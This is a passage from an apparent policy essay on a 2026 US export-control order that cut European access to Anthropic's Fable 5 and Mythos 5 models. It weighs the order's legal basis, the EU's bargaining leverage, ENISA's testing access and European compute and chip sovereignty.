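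The order seems to have been a hurried reaction rather than a considered policy towards Europe. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on current and future releases. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Anthropic also said it would give American officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and provide staff and computing power to test them. The AI Act gives the Commission no comparable routine access before release.

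OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners that same month because the US government asked it to. Requests like this may matter more to Europeans than formal orders, because a customer can challenge an order in court but would find it much harder to challenge a company's voluntary decision.

### Was access an export?

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model. Such controls normally apply to things that leave the country, such as chips, source code or the numerical "weights" that make up a model. A Fable 5 user in Lyon receives none of these, only answers to questions sent to Anthropic's servers.

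In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote access to software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's best counterargument, which is that a foreign laboratory could copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. The essay finds this unpersuasive because, under the export rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct its source code.

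The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It's hard to see how that rule could justify cutting off a hospital in Denmark.

The legal criticism is convincing, but it did little to help Europeans that month, because a company facing criminal penalties and a 90-minute deadline will obey the order before challenging it. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

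Americans also lost access to both models, which probably helped keep the suspension short. But if developers learn to check their users' nationality, as some now have reason to do, a future order could cut off only foreigners and would cause much less annoyance in Washington.

### Adding the buyer's loss

The EU's leverage over a company depends partly on what Europeans would lose if the company were excluded, though the usual account focuses mostly on what the company would lose. The hypothetical company with €2.0 billion of annual EU profit followed a rule that cost it €0.9 billion because it saw a 50% chance of being shut out for a year. That chance depends on how much shutting it out would hurt Europeans.

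When a regulator excludes a company, a buyer's loss is the benefit of the product beyond its price, minus the benefit of the best substitute, plus the cost of switching. The loss is small if the product has close rivals, but it could be several times the company's profit if European hospitals and banks rely on the product and cannot replace it. A sensible regulator will exclude the company only if doing so prevents more harm than it causes, counting any harm it prevents by making other companies behave better.

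The company can make the same estimate. If it concludes that Europeans would suffer badly, it may put the chance of exclusion at 10%. Defiance would then cost it an expected €0.2 billion in lost profit and €0.15 billion in fines, far less than compliance would.

A seller that leaves Europe can also lose less than its European profit. An AI developer needs computing power for every answer its model gives, whereas a social network can add users at almost no cost. If chips are scarce, an AI developer that leaves can use the freed capacity to serve customers elsewhere. If those customers would bring the invented company €1.8 billion in profit, leaving would cost it only €0.2 billion. Following the European rule would cost more than four times as much, so the company would leave.

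It is hard to say how often this happens. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let many subscribers use at most half of their weekly allowance on it, and after a week it charged them separately for the model. That looks like rationing, though it could also be ordinary pricing. Shortages may ease as companies build more data centres, and a developer that expects this would be reluctant to lose its European customers to a competitor.

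Once a government has forbidden a sale, the seller has almost no decision left to make. Anthropic would have lost its European Fable 5 customers in June even if it had followed every EU rule, and the Commission could not threaten to exclude a model that was already unavailable there. It could have threatened to exclude Anthropic's older models instead, but that would have punished the company for obeying its own government and taken away the substitutes Europeans were using.

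Most Europeans lost little from the order. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and customers could go back to the models they had used the week before. The EU's cyber defenders mainly lost time, since ENISA did not yet have Mythos. A similar order would do much more damage a year after a release, when companies have built the model into their products.

### Europe's appeal at Evian

The Commission first said it was studying the practical effects and that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, 2026). Virkkunen said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026).

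G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June and discussed a scheme to exempt "trusted partners", either countries or companies, from the American restrictions. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that wider access was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Von der Leyen presented Europe as a leading market for industrial AI (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026).

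Macron's argument was the stronger of the two. It rests on a form of market access leverage that needs no regulator, since each European company that worries about being cut off can buy elsewhere. But this leverage works slowly, and it puts pressure on American companies, which then have to persuade their own government.

The immediate results were modest, and the first trusted partners were all American. By late June the Commission was negotiating with the White House as well as with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). After the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for Glasswing's international partners.

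ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, five months after the first Mythos announcement. It got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after that model's release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The American order partly explains Anthropic's delay, because it interrupted the company's talks with ENISA, but Anthropic had already spent two months discussing Mythos with the Commission before it made an offer.

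The Next Web treats ENISA's access as an early example of the AI Act working, which may overstate the Act's role. Anthropic made its offer two months before the Commission could enforce the Act, and the Commission has not said whether its new powers made any difference. The approach of enforcement may well have helped, but so may OpenAI's competing offer. ENISA still had no access to a newer version, Mythos 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

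### Computing power and chip machines

Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and urged the EU to secure its own AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European experts agreed the episode was a warning but disagreed about what to do. The article also points to Europe's lack of large data centres, electricity and leading AI companies.

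The Commission wants to build "gigafactories", very large computing centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. It has also proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies. More computing power in Europe would help Mistral and others train better models. Even a model somewhat worse than Fable would reduce what Europeans lose when an American model becomes unavailable.

But the gigafactories would probably run mostly on chips designed by Nvidia, an American company, and Washington has a much clearer right to control exports of chips than access to a chatbot. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to 17 of the 27 EU countries. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. A European data centre would be safer than an American one once the chips had arrived, but it would still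 need new chips every few years.

European companies can also download a model and run it themselves in Europe, where nobody in Washington or Beijing can switch it off. Many of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, however, and a bank may not want to trust one with its security.

Supporters of a tougher policy often point to ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC uses these machines to make Nvidia's chips, so American AI companies depend on ASML even though they buy nothing from it directly. The EU could use this dependence if enough governments agreed, because the Anti-Coercion Instrument allows it to restrict exports.

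ASML gives Europe its strongest position in the AI supply chain, but it would be awkward to use. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California, so the United States could stop their production. Refusing to sell new machines would do little to current chip supplies, because TSMC already has many. Refusing to repair existing machines would work faster, but Taiwan would suffer first, and Europe needs the same chips. ASML would also lose some of its best customers. The threat is a reasonable way to deter a long and general American cut-off, but it makes very little sense in a dispute over ENISA's access to a model.

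### What European customers are worth

AI companies with ambitious revenue targets still have good reasons to want European customers. ChatGPT's search function averaged about 120 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025, up from about 41 million in the previous six months, according to OpenAI's reports under the Digital Services Act. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Anthropic said in November 2025 that Europe, the Middle East and Africa had become its fastest-growing region.

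These figures are a year old and measure use better than sales, and no EU sales figures are public. Many ChatGPT users pay nothing, and a company that uses AI may be using a European product or a very cheap one. Still, losing the EU market would hurt a developer that expects to keep growing, because most companies there have not yet started to use AI.

This reply is convincing for products like Fable 5, which a developer wants to sell to as many people as possible. It applies less to Mythos, because Anthropic chose to restrict that model and gave up the extra sales. For Mythos, the Commission has to rely on Anthropic's wish to protect its other European business. That wish may have helped ENISA get access, but an order from Washington overrode it.

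Growth in European use also affects leverage by raising both what the companies would lose by leaving and what Europeans would lose if the models became unavailable. Customers who can change suppliers easily would lose less. Spencer Fane advises companies to consider requiring their AI vendors to show that they are ready to switch to another model. If European businesses did this widely, an order against one American developer would hurt them less, and a Commission threat to remove that developer's model would be more credible. They would still be exposed to an order covering every American developer unless some of the substitutes came from outside the United States.
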